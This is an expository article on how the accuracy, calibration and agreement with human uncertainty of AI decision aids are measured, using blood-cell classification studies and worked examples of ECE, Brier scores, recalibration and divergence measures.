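# Accuracy, calibration and agreement with human uncertainty in AI decision aids

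## Decision aids and the measurement of accuracy and calibration

An AI decision aid gives a person a prediction before they make a decision. The prediction usually comes with a probability, which the person can use to judge how much to rely on it. Medical imaging and airport baggage screening are common settings. The outcome depends on both the system's output and how the person uses it.

Jennifer Trueblood, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, and her co-workers have studied such aids for classifying white blood cells. A neural network estimates the probability that a single stained cell in a photograph is a "blast". Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormal concentration of them in the blood is evidence of leukaemia. A person looks at the cell and the network's estimate, then decides which kind of cell it is. The task suits research because it is real medical work, novices reach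 about 65% accuracy after very little training, some images are hard even for experts, and a few hundred images are enough to train a network.

Accuracy is the share of cells that the aid classifies correctly. Calibration is how well its probabilities match observed frequencies. If the aid is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the cells it gives a 70% probability of being blasts are blasts. Agreement with human uncertainty is how close the aid's probabilities are, cell by cell, to those that people express or that their votes imply. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, proposed judging decision aids by all three and found a trade-off between calibration and agreement with people. Accuracy and calibration come first here because measuring them requires only the aid's outputs and the true classes.

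### Labels and accuracy

Measuring an aid's accuracy requires a correct label for each image. For the blood-cell images, three specialists in blood pathology at Vanderbilt University Medical Center independently classified every photograph and rated its difficulty. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, used only images on which all three agreed, and took the agreed class as the truth. That left 549 images, 266 of blasts and 283 of other cells. The set includes hard images but none on which the experts disagreed, so it cannot be used to measure accuracy on cells whose class the experts dispute.

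A network that outputs a probability needs a cut-off before its accuracy can be measured. The cut-off is usually 50%, with anything above it counted as "blast" and anything below it as "non-blast". Epping and colleagues score an output of exactly 50% as half right. Accuracy therefore ignores how far above or below 50% an output is. A blast that gets 51% and a blast that gets 99% add the same amount to accuracy, although a doctor would surely treat the two outputs differently.

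The labels used to train a network are distinct from those used to score it. A hard label names one class, while a soft label spreads probability over the classes. If seven of ten annotators call a cell a blast, its hard label is "blast" and its soft label is 70% blast, 30% non-blast. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes collapsing annotators' answers into one label as standard practice, and argues that this forces a model into false confidence on ambiguous cases. Annotators can also give probabilities directly. Epping and colleagues asked annotators how likely each cell was to be a blast, from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers and converted the average into a hard label using a 50% threshold. In *Harnessing Human Uncertainty*, the same group corrected the judgments and trained on the resulting probabilities as soft labels.

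### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Write X for the image, Y for the truth (1 for a blast, 0 for anything else) and f(X) for the aid's probability of a blast. The aid is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that among all the patients to whom a calibrated system assigns a 70% probability of a disease, about 70% have it. This definition concerns groups of cases. A single cell either is a blast or isn't, so its outcome can't show that 70% was the wrong probability for it.

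Here is an invented aid, tested on twenty cells, of which ten are blasts.

| Aid's probability of blast | Cells | Blasts among them | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 15 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 15 points |

The aid is correct on 14 of the 20 cells, an accuracy of 70%. Below the cut-off, it is correct on six of the eight cells at 10% and one of the two at 40%. The counts above the cut-off are the same.

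A reliability diagram plots the first column of such a table against the fourth, with the aid's probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated aid would put every point on the diagonal. This aid's points lie above the diagonal on the left (25% observed where it gave 10%) and below it on the right (75% where it gave 90%). The curve is flatter than the diagonal because the aid's probabilities are over-extreme, meaning closer to 0 and 1 than its ability to tell the classes apart warrants. Under-extreme probabilities, which are too close to one half, give a curve steeper than the diagonal. Human judgments tend to give a flat curve. The novices of Epping and colleagues are a strong example, since 28% of the cells to which they gave about 0% were blasts, compared with only 68% of the cells to which they gave about 100%.

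Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap between average probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |pₖ − qₖ|.

Here n is the number of cases, nₖ the number in bin k, pₖ the average stated probability there and qₖ the observed frequency. For the invented aid, sixteen of the twenty cells are in bins with a gap of 0.15 and four are in bins with a gap of 0.10. ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14, an average gap of 14 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency.

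Papers on classifiers with many classes often use a slightly different version of ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which revived interest in calibration among machine-learning researchers, compares the network's confidence in its predicted class with how often that prediction is right. With two classes, this version can miss an error that ECE computed on blast probabilities catches. Suppose an aid gives a 90% chance of "blast" to 100 cells, of which 80 are blasts, and a 10% chance to another 100, of which none are. It overstates the chance of a blast by ten percentage points in both groups, so the ECE computed on blast probabilities is 0.10. But its confidence is 90% in all 200 predictions, and 180 of them are right, so the ECE computed on confidence is zero. A consistent bias towards one class matters a great deal to a doctor, so the version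 based on blast probabilities is safer to use for a task like this.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Weather forecasters met these problems long before anyone built a neural network for blood cells. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau at a time when meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade a forecast. The score that carries Brier's name is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

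Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if case i is a blast and 0 if not. Zero is perfect. In the table, a cell at 90% that is a blast costs 0.01, and a cell at 90% that is not costs 0.81. Adding up all twenty penalties gives 4.40, and dividing by twenty gives 0.22. Four confident mistakes, two at each end of the scale, account for 3.24 of the 4.40.

A little algebra shows what the score rewards. Take a group of cells that all get probability p and of which a share q are blasts. Their average penalty is

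q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The choice of p affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. An aid therefore gets its best expected score by giving the true frequency. The second term depends on how mixed the group is. It is zero when the group is all blasts or all other cells, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the group is evenly mixed.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts. With b for the base rate, the overall share of blasts, the average of q(1 − q) over the groups equals b(1 − b) minus the spread of the q's around b. Hence

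Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution,

with

- uncertainty = b(1 − b),
- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(pₖ − qₖ)²,
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(qₖ − b)².

The uncertainty term depends only on the set of cells, so it is the same for every aid tested on that set. Reliability is the calibration error, calculated with squared gaps instead of the absolute gaps used in ECE. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies at different stated probabilities differ from the base rate, and so how well the aid separates the cells. The decomposition is exact when all the cells in a group get the same probability, and slightly off when a bin mixes different probabilities.

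For the invented aid, b is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.25. Reliability is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.02. Resolution is 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05, since the two middle groups have outcome rates equal to the base rate and add nothing. The sum is 0.25 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.22, as before.

Two more invented aids show that an aid can score well on one measure and badly on another. The first gives all twenty cells a 50% chance of being a blast. The second gives only 40% or 60%, but it sorts the cells well, since nine of the ten cells at 60% are blasts, compared with one of the ten at 40%.

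| Aid | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid from the first table | 70% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Always 50% | 50% (a coin toss) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only 40% or 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The aid that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cells to which it gives 50% are blasts, but it is useless because its output is the same for every image. When blasts are rarer, such an aid also has higher accuracy. If one cell in ten is a blast, an aid that always gives 10% has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 90%, yet it never flags a blast. Resolution reveals the problem because it is zero for any aid that gives every cell the same probability.

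The timid aid has the worst calibration of the three but the best Brier score. It gives 60% where 90% would be right, but its ranking of the cells is by far the most informative. Real systems behave like this too. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a network that classified about 94% of blood cells correctly but had a reliability of 0.036, a typical calibration gap of about 19 percentage points. Its training labels came from people's probability judgments, and it reproduced a human level of certainty, which was far too low for its own accuracy.

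Networks trained on hard labels more often err toward overconfidence. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small, old network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that later designs have only partly corrected this overconfidence.

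Resolution also doesn't determine how useful an aid is to someone who has to act on its probabilities. Hegeman and colleagues construct two perfectly calibrated aids, each with a resolution of 1/12. Aid A gives 0% to a sixth of the cells, 100% to another sixth and 50% to the rest. Aid B gives about 21% to half of the cells and about 79% to the other half. A doctor intervenes whenever the probability exceeds a threshold, which is low if missing a case is very harmful and higher if needless treatment is. Hegeman and colleagues measure an aid's value by how far its probabilities exceed the threshold on average, counting zero for every cell that falls short. At a threshold of 25%, A's value is 0.29 and B's is 0.27, because A identifies some cells that are certainly harmless, whereas B's low-probability group is only just below the threshold. At 50%, A's value is 0.08 and B's is 0.14, because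 A leaves two thirds of the cells undecided. Since the better aid depends on the threshold, no single score can rank the two for every doctor.

### What bins and small samples do to the number

Calibration is defined for exact probabilities, but a network can output millions of different ones. Hardly any two cells share a value, so nobody can observe how often cells assigned a probability of, say, 0.7316 are blasts. Researchers therefore group cells with similar probabilities into bins, and the choice of bins affects the measured calibration.

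The ECE of the invented aid from the first table changes with the number of bins, even though the aid itself stays the same. Four bins of equal width keep its four groups separate and give an ECE of 0.14. Three bins of equal width put the 40% and 60% cells together, so their errors cancel and ECE falls to 0.12. With a single bin, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 50%, so ECE is zero. Chatterjee and Barber point to a published example of the same failure, in which binned ECE is zero although the model is miscalibrated. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) derives a general inequality for models that predict a continuous quantity, showing that with unlimited data, averaging within bins can lower the apparent error but never raise it.

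On a finite test set, narrow bins cause the opposite problem and make the measured ECE too high. If an aid gives a 50% probability to cells that really are blasts half of the time, any gap between the prediction and the observed frequency is due to chance. In a bin with only two such cells, the observed frequency will be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the gap averages 25 percentage points. With ten cells it averages about 12 points, and with a hundred about 4. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these chance errors add up across bins instead of cancelling.

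The effect is large enough to account for the calibration error in the first table. A perfectly calibrated aid that gave 10% to eight cells, 40% to two, 60% to two and 90% to eight would show an ECE of about 0.13 on average when tested on those twenty cells. The invented aid's ECE of 0.14 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, though it would be strong evidence if the same frequencies held over twenty thousand cells.

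Bins therefore need to be narrow enough to reveal calibration errors but wide enough that chance variation isn't mistaken for error. Kipnis calculates this balance for a constructed example with 5,000 test cases and errors that swing back and forth fifty times across the scale. In that example, a tester who wants the chances of a false alarm and of a miss to total no more than 10% can use up to 303 bins. Errors are unlikely to vary this sharply in practice, and smoother patterns need fewer bins.

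Round numbers also make calibration harder to measure, because both people and language models tend to answer in multiples of five or ten. *Rescaling confidence*, a 2026 paper on the confidence that language models put into words, tested GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice exam questions and found that its stated confidence clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100. The paper reports that ECE for the same set of answers differed by up to 13%, in relative terms, between ten bins and twenty, because a small shift of a boundary moved a whole cluster into another bin. Hegeman and colleagues had the same problem with human answers. They used five bins and computed each measure twice, once with boundary values in the lower bin and once with them in the upper, then averaged the results.

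Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a fixed number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that adds bins until noise stops accuracy from rising from each bin to the next. Chatterjee and Barber use no bins. They sort the cases by stated probability and multiply each case's error (outcome minus probability) by the error of its neighbour in the list. If the aid is calibrated, positive and negative products tend to cancel, and the average is close to zero. If the aid states 90% when the right probability is 75%, both errors in a pair are negative on average, so the average product is positive.

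No repair is complete, because Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no method can dependably estimate the true calibration error for every combination of model and data, however large the test set, without an assumption about how smoothly the error varies. The assumption is mild for most real models. Still, an ECE quoted without the number of bins and the number of cases means little, and a difference of a point or two between aids tested on a few hundred images may be noise.

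### Recalibration

An aid whose probabilities are systematically wrong is easy to correct. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities without changing the network, using a curve fitted on cases with known answers that the network was not trained on.

*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method. It divides the raw scores that a network computes for each class by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the predicted class. Guo and colleagues found the method "surprisingly effective". It cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% and did better than more flexible methods on the image tasks. Some of those methods sort predictions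 into bins and reassign each bin's probability, which can change the predicted class and tended to reduce accuracy.

The blood-cell researchers use the linear in log-odds function, or LLO, which psychologists had applied to human probability judgments. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so that 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds. The function is

logit f(p) = α · logit p + β.

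In terms of odds, the adjustment raises the original odds to the power α and multiplies the result by e^β. With α = 2 and β = 0, the 4 to 1 odds of an 80% judgment become 16 to 1, or about 94%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, they become 2 to 1, or about 67%. A 20% judgment moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, to about 6% when α = 2 and 33% when α = 0.5. An α between 0 and 1 therefore corrects over-extreme probabilities, and an α above 1 corrects under-extreme ones. Hegeman and colleagues interpret a fitted α below 1 as a sign that a person expresses more certainty than their judgments justify.

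The other parameter, β, shifts every judgment up or down. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, a judgment of 50% becomes 73%, which corrects for someone who consistently puts the chance of a blast too low. A negative β corrects for someone who puts it too high. If α = 1 and β = 0, the judgments don't change. Epping and colleagues also allow α below zero, which reverses the order of the judgments, for the rare annotator who has learned the two kinds of cell the wrong way round. A logistic regression of the true classes on the logits of the stated probabilities gives the two values.

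For two classes, temperature scaling is the special case with α = 1/T and β = 0. Both methods assume that the errors follow one smooth curve. If an aid is overconfident about one type of non-blast and underconfident about another, either method can produce a good reliability diagram without correcting either fault.

The aid from the first table needs α = 0.5 and β = 0. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%, which exactly match the observed frequencies. The 40% and 60% groups move to about 45% and 55%, but the observed frequency in both is 50%. ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.01 and the Brier score from 0.22 to just over 0.20. Resolution stays at 0.05 because the cells remain in the same groups and only the probability assigned to each group changes.

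Accuracy stays at 70% because recalibrating with β = 0 and a positive α never changes a predicted class. Probabilities above 50% have positive logits and those below 50% have negative logits, and multiplying a logit by a positive α cannot change its sign, so every cell stays on the same side of the cut-off. Hegeman and colleagues relied on this property when they recalibrated their 94% accurate network. They corrected only how extreme its probabilities were, and the correction moved them to 10% or below or to 90% or above on more than four fifths of the images. Reliability fell from 0.036 to 0.005, and accuracy did not change.

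A nonzero β moves cells across the 50% threshold. The recalibrated probability reaches 50% where logit p = −β/α, which is at about p = 12% when α = 0.5 and β = 1. A cell originally rated at 20%, and so classified as a non-blast, is recalibrated to 58% and classified as a blast. This raises accuracy if the aid did underrate blasts, and lowers it if the fitted β mostly reflects chance in a small sample.

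Calibration error can also be defined through recalibration, without bins. Berta and colleagues define it as the improvement in score that the best possible recalibration would bring. For the Brier score, this improvement is Murphy's reliability term. Replacing every probability in the first table with its observed frequency would lower the score from 0.22 to 0.20, an improvement of 0.02. Berta and colleagues fit the recalibration curve on one part of the data and measure the improvement on another, because measuring it on the cells used to fit the curve would overstate it. The resulting estimate is too low on average, while binned ECE is too high.

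Whatever the method, the curve is right only for cells like those used to fit it. The blood-cell experiments use sets in which about half of the cells are blasts. Suppose an aid calibrated on such a set gives a cell a 70% probability of being a blast, and a laboratory then uses the aid on samples in which one cell in twenty is a blast, with blasts and non-blasts looking the same as before. Dividing the odds of 7 to 3 by 19 gives the right probability for that cell, about 11%. In LLO terms, this correction requires a β of about −2.9 and no change in α.

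## Measuring agreement with human uncertainty

People differ in how unsure they are and why, so a score for agreement with human uncertainty depends on who the people are and how they gave their answers, as well as on the formula.

### Where human uncertainty comes from

A person sorting blood cells can be unsure for several reasons. The photograph may be blurred or the cell badly stained. The cell itself may be ambiguous, since blasts mature gradually into other cells and some are only partly mature. The person may lack the skill to tell blasts from other cells. Two skilled people may also see the same features but disagree about where the category "blast" ends. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) adds differences in cultural and background knowledge, which probably matter more for text than for cells.

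Sharper photographs, more training or clearer definitions would each remove some of the annotators' doubt about how to classify cells, but would not settle a cell that is halfway between two types. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the case itself aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the observer's limits epistemic. The distinction matters for a decision aid because one that reproduces the doubts of unpractised annotators reflects their inexperience rather than how ambiguous the cells are.

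People's answers rarely show whether their doubt comes from a lack of knowledge or from ambiguity in the image. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, used photographs of everyday things such as cars and airplanes, and assumed that lack of knowledge plays little part there. That assumption would fail for novices looking at blood cells, but it is safer for digits, which everyone can read. Pavlovic and colleagues had people re-label ordinary handwritten digits and artificial ones that a generator had made by blending two different digits. The annotators were unanimous on 60% of the ordinary digits but on only 19% of the blended ones, so ambiguity in the image can cause a great deal of disagreement by itself.

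Researchers use "human uncertainty" for both one person's doubt and disagreement among people, but the two are different. Suppose ten people each judge the same three hypothetical cells.

| Cell | What the ten people think | Share voting "blast" | Average probability of blast | Pairs of people whose votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All say 51% | 100% | 51% | 0% |
| B | Five say 99%, five say 1% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
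| C | All say 99% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

Votes do not distinguish cell A from cell C, because a vote records only which class a person thinks is more likely. Average probabilities barely distinguish A from B, even though everyone is unsure about A and no one is unsure about B. A doctor who asked for a second opinion on B might well hear the opposite of the first, whereas a second opinion on A would give the same answer with the same doubt.

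### Votes, probabilities and "unsure"

Researchers usually measure human uncertainty by asking many people to choose one class each and treating the vote shares as probabilities. CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs in ten classes, has about 51 votes per image. Votes do not record how unsure each person was, and response bias, a tendency to give one answer more than the others, can skew them. Epping and colleagues note that unequal base rates are one cause of this bias.

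Vote shares are reliable only with many voters, for the same reason that bins need many cells. If 70% of a large population would call a cell a blast, the share among six voters will differ from 70% by about 15 percentage points on average, and the share among fifty by about 5. Epping and colleagues report that the accuracy of crowd labels typically levels off at around ten annotations per image, but measuring the size of the majority takes more annotations than identifying the majority class.

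Asking annotators for probabilities gets more information from each person. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, give a case like cell A as a reason for doing so. They recruited 248 people to label 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs, mostly ones on which earlier voters had disagreed. Each person named the most likely class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. About six people per image were enough to produce labels broadly similar to those from 51 voters. But each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six answers take 192 seconds and 51 votes take about 92, so the method needs fewer annotators but more of their time in total. It could still be worthwhile when the annotators are pathologists.

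The probabilities people state carry the biases that the LLO function corrects. Novices in the study by Epping and colleagues, for example, favoured the two ends of the scale and exactly 50%. Collins and colleagues warn that "50%" may mean different things to different annotators. They also had to decide how to distribute any probability that annotators left unassigned. If someone gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", the remaining 10% can be spread over all the other classes or only over those the person has not ruled out. Recalibrating each annotator's answers reduces the bias, but the corrected probabilities are no longer the ones the annotator gave.

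Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six annotators per image. They didn't ask for numerical probabilities because people are poorly calibrated when they have to produce them. They asked about every digit separately because people who tick options on a list tend to stop at the first plausible one. Turning the answers into probabilities requires a weight for "unsure", which the annotators don't provide. If someone answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, equal weights give 50% to each digit, while counting "unsure" as half a "yes" gives 67% to 4 and 33% to 9.

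Models can't easily replace human annotators. A model had already assigned label probabilities to the blended digits, but when people relabelled them, the most likely class changed for about a third of the images.

### Measures of distance

Suppose seven of ten annotators call a cell a blast, and an aid gives it a 90% probability of being one. Write h for the human distribution (70% blast, 30% non-blast) and m for the aid's (90% and 10%). The cross-entropy of the aid to the human distribution is

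H(h, m) = −Σₖ hₖ log₂ mₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes. To interpret it, draw one annotator's vote at random and charge the aid a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to that vote shrinks. The average penalty here is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32 = 1.10 bits.

Cross-entropy is above zero even when agreement is perfect. An aid that gave exactly 70% would score 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the human distribution:

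H(h) = −Σₖ hₖ log₂ hₖ.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For two classes, it is zero when everyone votes the same way and reaches 1 bit when the votes split evenly. A test set with many disputed cells therefore produces a high cross-entropy however good the aid is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts this floor:

KL(h‖m) = Σₖ hₖ log₂(hₖ / mₖ) = H(h, m) − H(h) = 1.10 − 0.88 = 0.22 bits.

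Pavlovic and colleagues use this divergence as their main measure, with the human distribution first. In this order, it is infinite only if the aid gives zero probability to a class that an annotator chose. In the reverse order, it would be infinite whenever the annotators were unanimous and the aid was less than fully certain. Even with the human distribution first, a few near-certain predictions can dominate the average over a test set. On the example cell, the divergence is 1.12 bits for an aid with 99% confidence, five times its value at 90%.

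Total variation distance is easier to read:

TVD(h, m) = ½ Σₖ |hₖ − mₖ|.

With two classes, the total variation distance is the gap between the aid's and the annotators' probabilities of a blast, here 0.20. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, use it to compare models with human votes, and argue that calibration to the majority label is the wrong target where people disagree. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total variation distance penalises an aid at 50% and an aid at 90% equally, because both are 20 points from the annotators' 70%.

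The table compares five possible answers for the same cell.

| Aid's probability of blast | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Total variation distance | Aid's entropy minus human entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| 99% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.29 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

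The last column compares only how unsure the aid and the annotators are. An aid at 30% is exactly as unsure as the annotators but favours the other class, so the difference in entropy is zero. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) therefore reports two measures of how well language models match a human panel choosing between pairs of charts. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of Kullback–Leibler that stays between 0 and 1. The second is the median difference in entropy, which shows whether the model is typically more certain than the panel, though large errors in both directions can leave it near zero. The paper calls the second measure "calibration", and Baan and colleagues use the same word for distance from human votes, so a claim that a model is "calibrated" may refer to people's opinions rather than the truth.

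### Correlation of entropies

Mendes and colleagues found no strong correlation between human and model entropy, although they had expected one. They tested six ways of training a network or estimating its uncertainty on three sets of photographs. The best correlation was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H. It was 0.005, indistinguishable from zero, on CIFAR-N, which has the same kind of photographs but only about four to six votes for each. On ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added visual noise, it was 0.35.

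A handful of votes gives only a crude estimate of human entropy. Five votes on two classes, for example, can produce only three values: 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits. This weakens any correlation, but it can't fully explain the result on CIFAR-N, because ImageNet-16H has equally few votes and gave the highest correlation. The noise added to the ImageNet-16H images probably helped by making some much harder than others. Two measures of human uncertainty don't match perfectly either. Collins and colleagues found that the entropy of their probability-based labels correlated at 0.60 with that of the CIFAR-10H votes. Their images were mostly ambiguous, so 0.60 is only a rough benchmark for the 0.24 that Mendes and colleagues found.

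A high correlation does not guarantee close agreement. If an aid's entropy were always a tenth of the annotators', the correlation would be 1, yet the aid would be nearly certain about every cell. Neither the correlation nor the difference in entropy depends on which class the aid prefers.

### The chance that two raters disagree

A hospital might want an aid to pick out the cells that need a second opinion. The aid should then estimate the chance that two raters would give different answers. If a share q of all raters would call the cell a blast, that chance is 2q(1 − q). With actual votes, it can be estimated by counting the pairs that disagree. In the example, the ten votes split seven to three, so 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47%.

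It is tempting to put the aid's probability p into the same formula. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, explain why this can fail even if p matches the raters' votes on average. Imagine that an aid gives 50% to a large group of cells. If each cell splits the raters evenly, two raters disagree half of the time. If the raters are unanimous on every cell, calling half of the cells blasts and the other half non-blasts, two raters never disagree. The aid's 50% matches the overall share of blast votes in both cases. In general,

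chance of disagreement = 2p(1 − p) − 2 Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q among the cells that get probability p. The aid therefore has to predict how much q varies as well as its average. Mimori and colleagues devised a recalibration method that does this. On images from a study of myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood disorders, it made the predicted chances of disagreement much more reliable. Even a perfect prediction of disagreement would say nothing about which class is right, or about doubt that all the raters share, as with cell A.

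Small panels inflate the measured distance between people and an aid, just as small bins inflate measured calibration error. Mimori and colleagues correct the squared distance by subtracting the amount expected from chance. For one class, this is h(1 − h)/(n − 1), where n is the number of votes and h is the share for that class. In the example, the squared distance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the correction is 0.21/9 = 0.023, which removes more than half of it. The correction requires at least two votes per cell, and many medical datasets have only one.

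Baan and colleagues dealt with the problem by measuring how well a small human panel would do. They used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They drew 20 of the 100 votes, treated the share for each answer as a model's prediction, and compared it with the share among all 100. Two such samples had almost the same distribution of errors. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the task, had an average total variation distance of 0.26 from the human votes. Its errors on individual items were far larger than those of the small panels, so its distance from people was much more than sampling noise.

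### Whose uncertainty is the standard

All of these measures take h as given, but h depends on whom the researchers ask. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the 300 novices' initial judgments of blood cells were much too extreme. Almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Their average α in the LLO function was about 0.28, which means that a stated 90% corresponded to a calibrated probability of only about 65%. An aid that matched their stated probabilities would be just as overconfident.

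Averaging a crowd's estimates can show doubt that nobody in the crowd expressed. If 65 novices give an event a probability of 100% and 35 give it 0%, the average is 65%, even though every novice was certain. An aid can therefore agree closely with the crowd's average but differ widely from nearly everyone in it.

The three experts agreed on every image in the blood-cell set, so their uncertainty shows in their difficulty ratings rather than their votes. Epping and colleagues trained and tested networks on 489 images, 83 of which fell into the hardest of five categories based on those ratings.

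The choice of which group of people to compare against can reverse the ranking of two aids. In a hypothetical example, all the experts call a cell a blast, while novices give that label a probability of 65% on average. One aid gives it 90% and another gives it 65%. The first aid agrees better with the experts' votes (a total variation distance of 0.10, compared with 0.35 for the second), but the second agrees better with the novices' average (0, compared with 0.25 for the first).

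Differences between real reference groups are harder to isolate. Collins and colleagues scored networks trained partly on CIFAR-10H votes against two sets of human labels. The cross-entropy was 1.33 on held-out CIFAR-10H labels and 2.56 on labels they collected themselves. Part of the gap may come from the annotators, since those for CIFAR-10H had to meet a minimum accuracy, whereas Collins and colleagues excluded nobody for low accuracy alone. But the test images also differed. The second set had only 100, mostly chosen for their ambiguity, and ambiguous images raise cross-entropy regardless of who labels them.

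The choice of whose uncertainty to compare with the aid's depends on the purpose of the score. Experts are the best standard for identifying inherently ambiguous cells, preferably when they give probabilities and the cells they disagree on are included. If there are too few experts, a skilled crowd can supply more judgments, with fewer mistakes than novices make. Predicting when an aid's uncertainty will surprise its user requires a measure of that user's own uncertainty, which may change with practice. Human-alignment also involves the user's confidence, but it concerns how the user's confidence and the aid's jointly relate to the outcome, and it does not require the two to be equal.

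### CytoDiffusion and the experts

An aid can track which cases experts find difficult without being trained on data about human doubt. In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025) built CytoDiffusion by adapting an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It sorts blood-cell images into ten classes, including blasts and a class for artefacts. To classify a cell, CytoDiffusion adds noise to its image, predicts that noise assuming each class in turn, and picks the class with the smallest error. It was trained on hard labels. On the researchers' own dataset, it classified 89.4% of the test images correctly.

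CytoDiffusion's confidence is the gap between its two smallest errors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is not a probability, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation distance don't apply to it. Deltadahl and colleagues instead borrowed the psychometric curve, which psychologists use to relate a person's accuracy to the strength of a signal, such as the loudness of a tone. They put confidence in place of signal strength:

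accuracy at confidence x = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · S(x).

The function S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the accuracy expected from guessing, here 1/10 because there are ten classes. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains when confidence is highest. The threshold of S is the confidence at which it reaches 80%, and its width is the range of confidence over which it climbs. If confidence is a good index of difficulty, accuracy should rise smoothly along such a curve.

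The human data came from six experts with between 5 and 34 years of experience. As Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier version of the paper, each expert labelled 1,000 images, including 200 that all six labelled. The experts also rated their confidence as high, moderate, low or none, which the researchers converted to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and averaged for each image.

On the 1,000 test images of the 2025 version, CytoDiffusion's accuracy followed the curve closely. A vision transformer, a more conventional image classifier, also fitted well overall, but its accuracy did not rise steadily at high confidence, where a doctor would most want to rely on it. The researchers then plotted individual experts' accuracy, judged against the experts' consensus, first against CytoDiffusion's confidence and then against the experts' average confidence. CytoDiffusion's confidence gave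 the better fit for the expert whose curves they show. Across all six experts, CytoDiffusion's confidence also separated the stronger from the weaker more clearly. Experts thus departed from the consensus more often on the cells about which CytoDiffusion was unsure.

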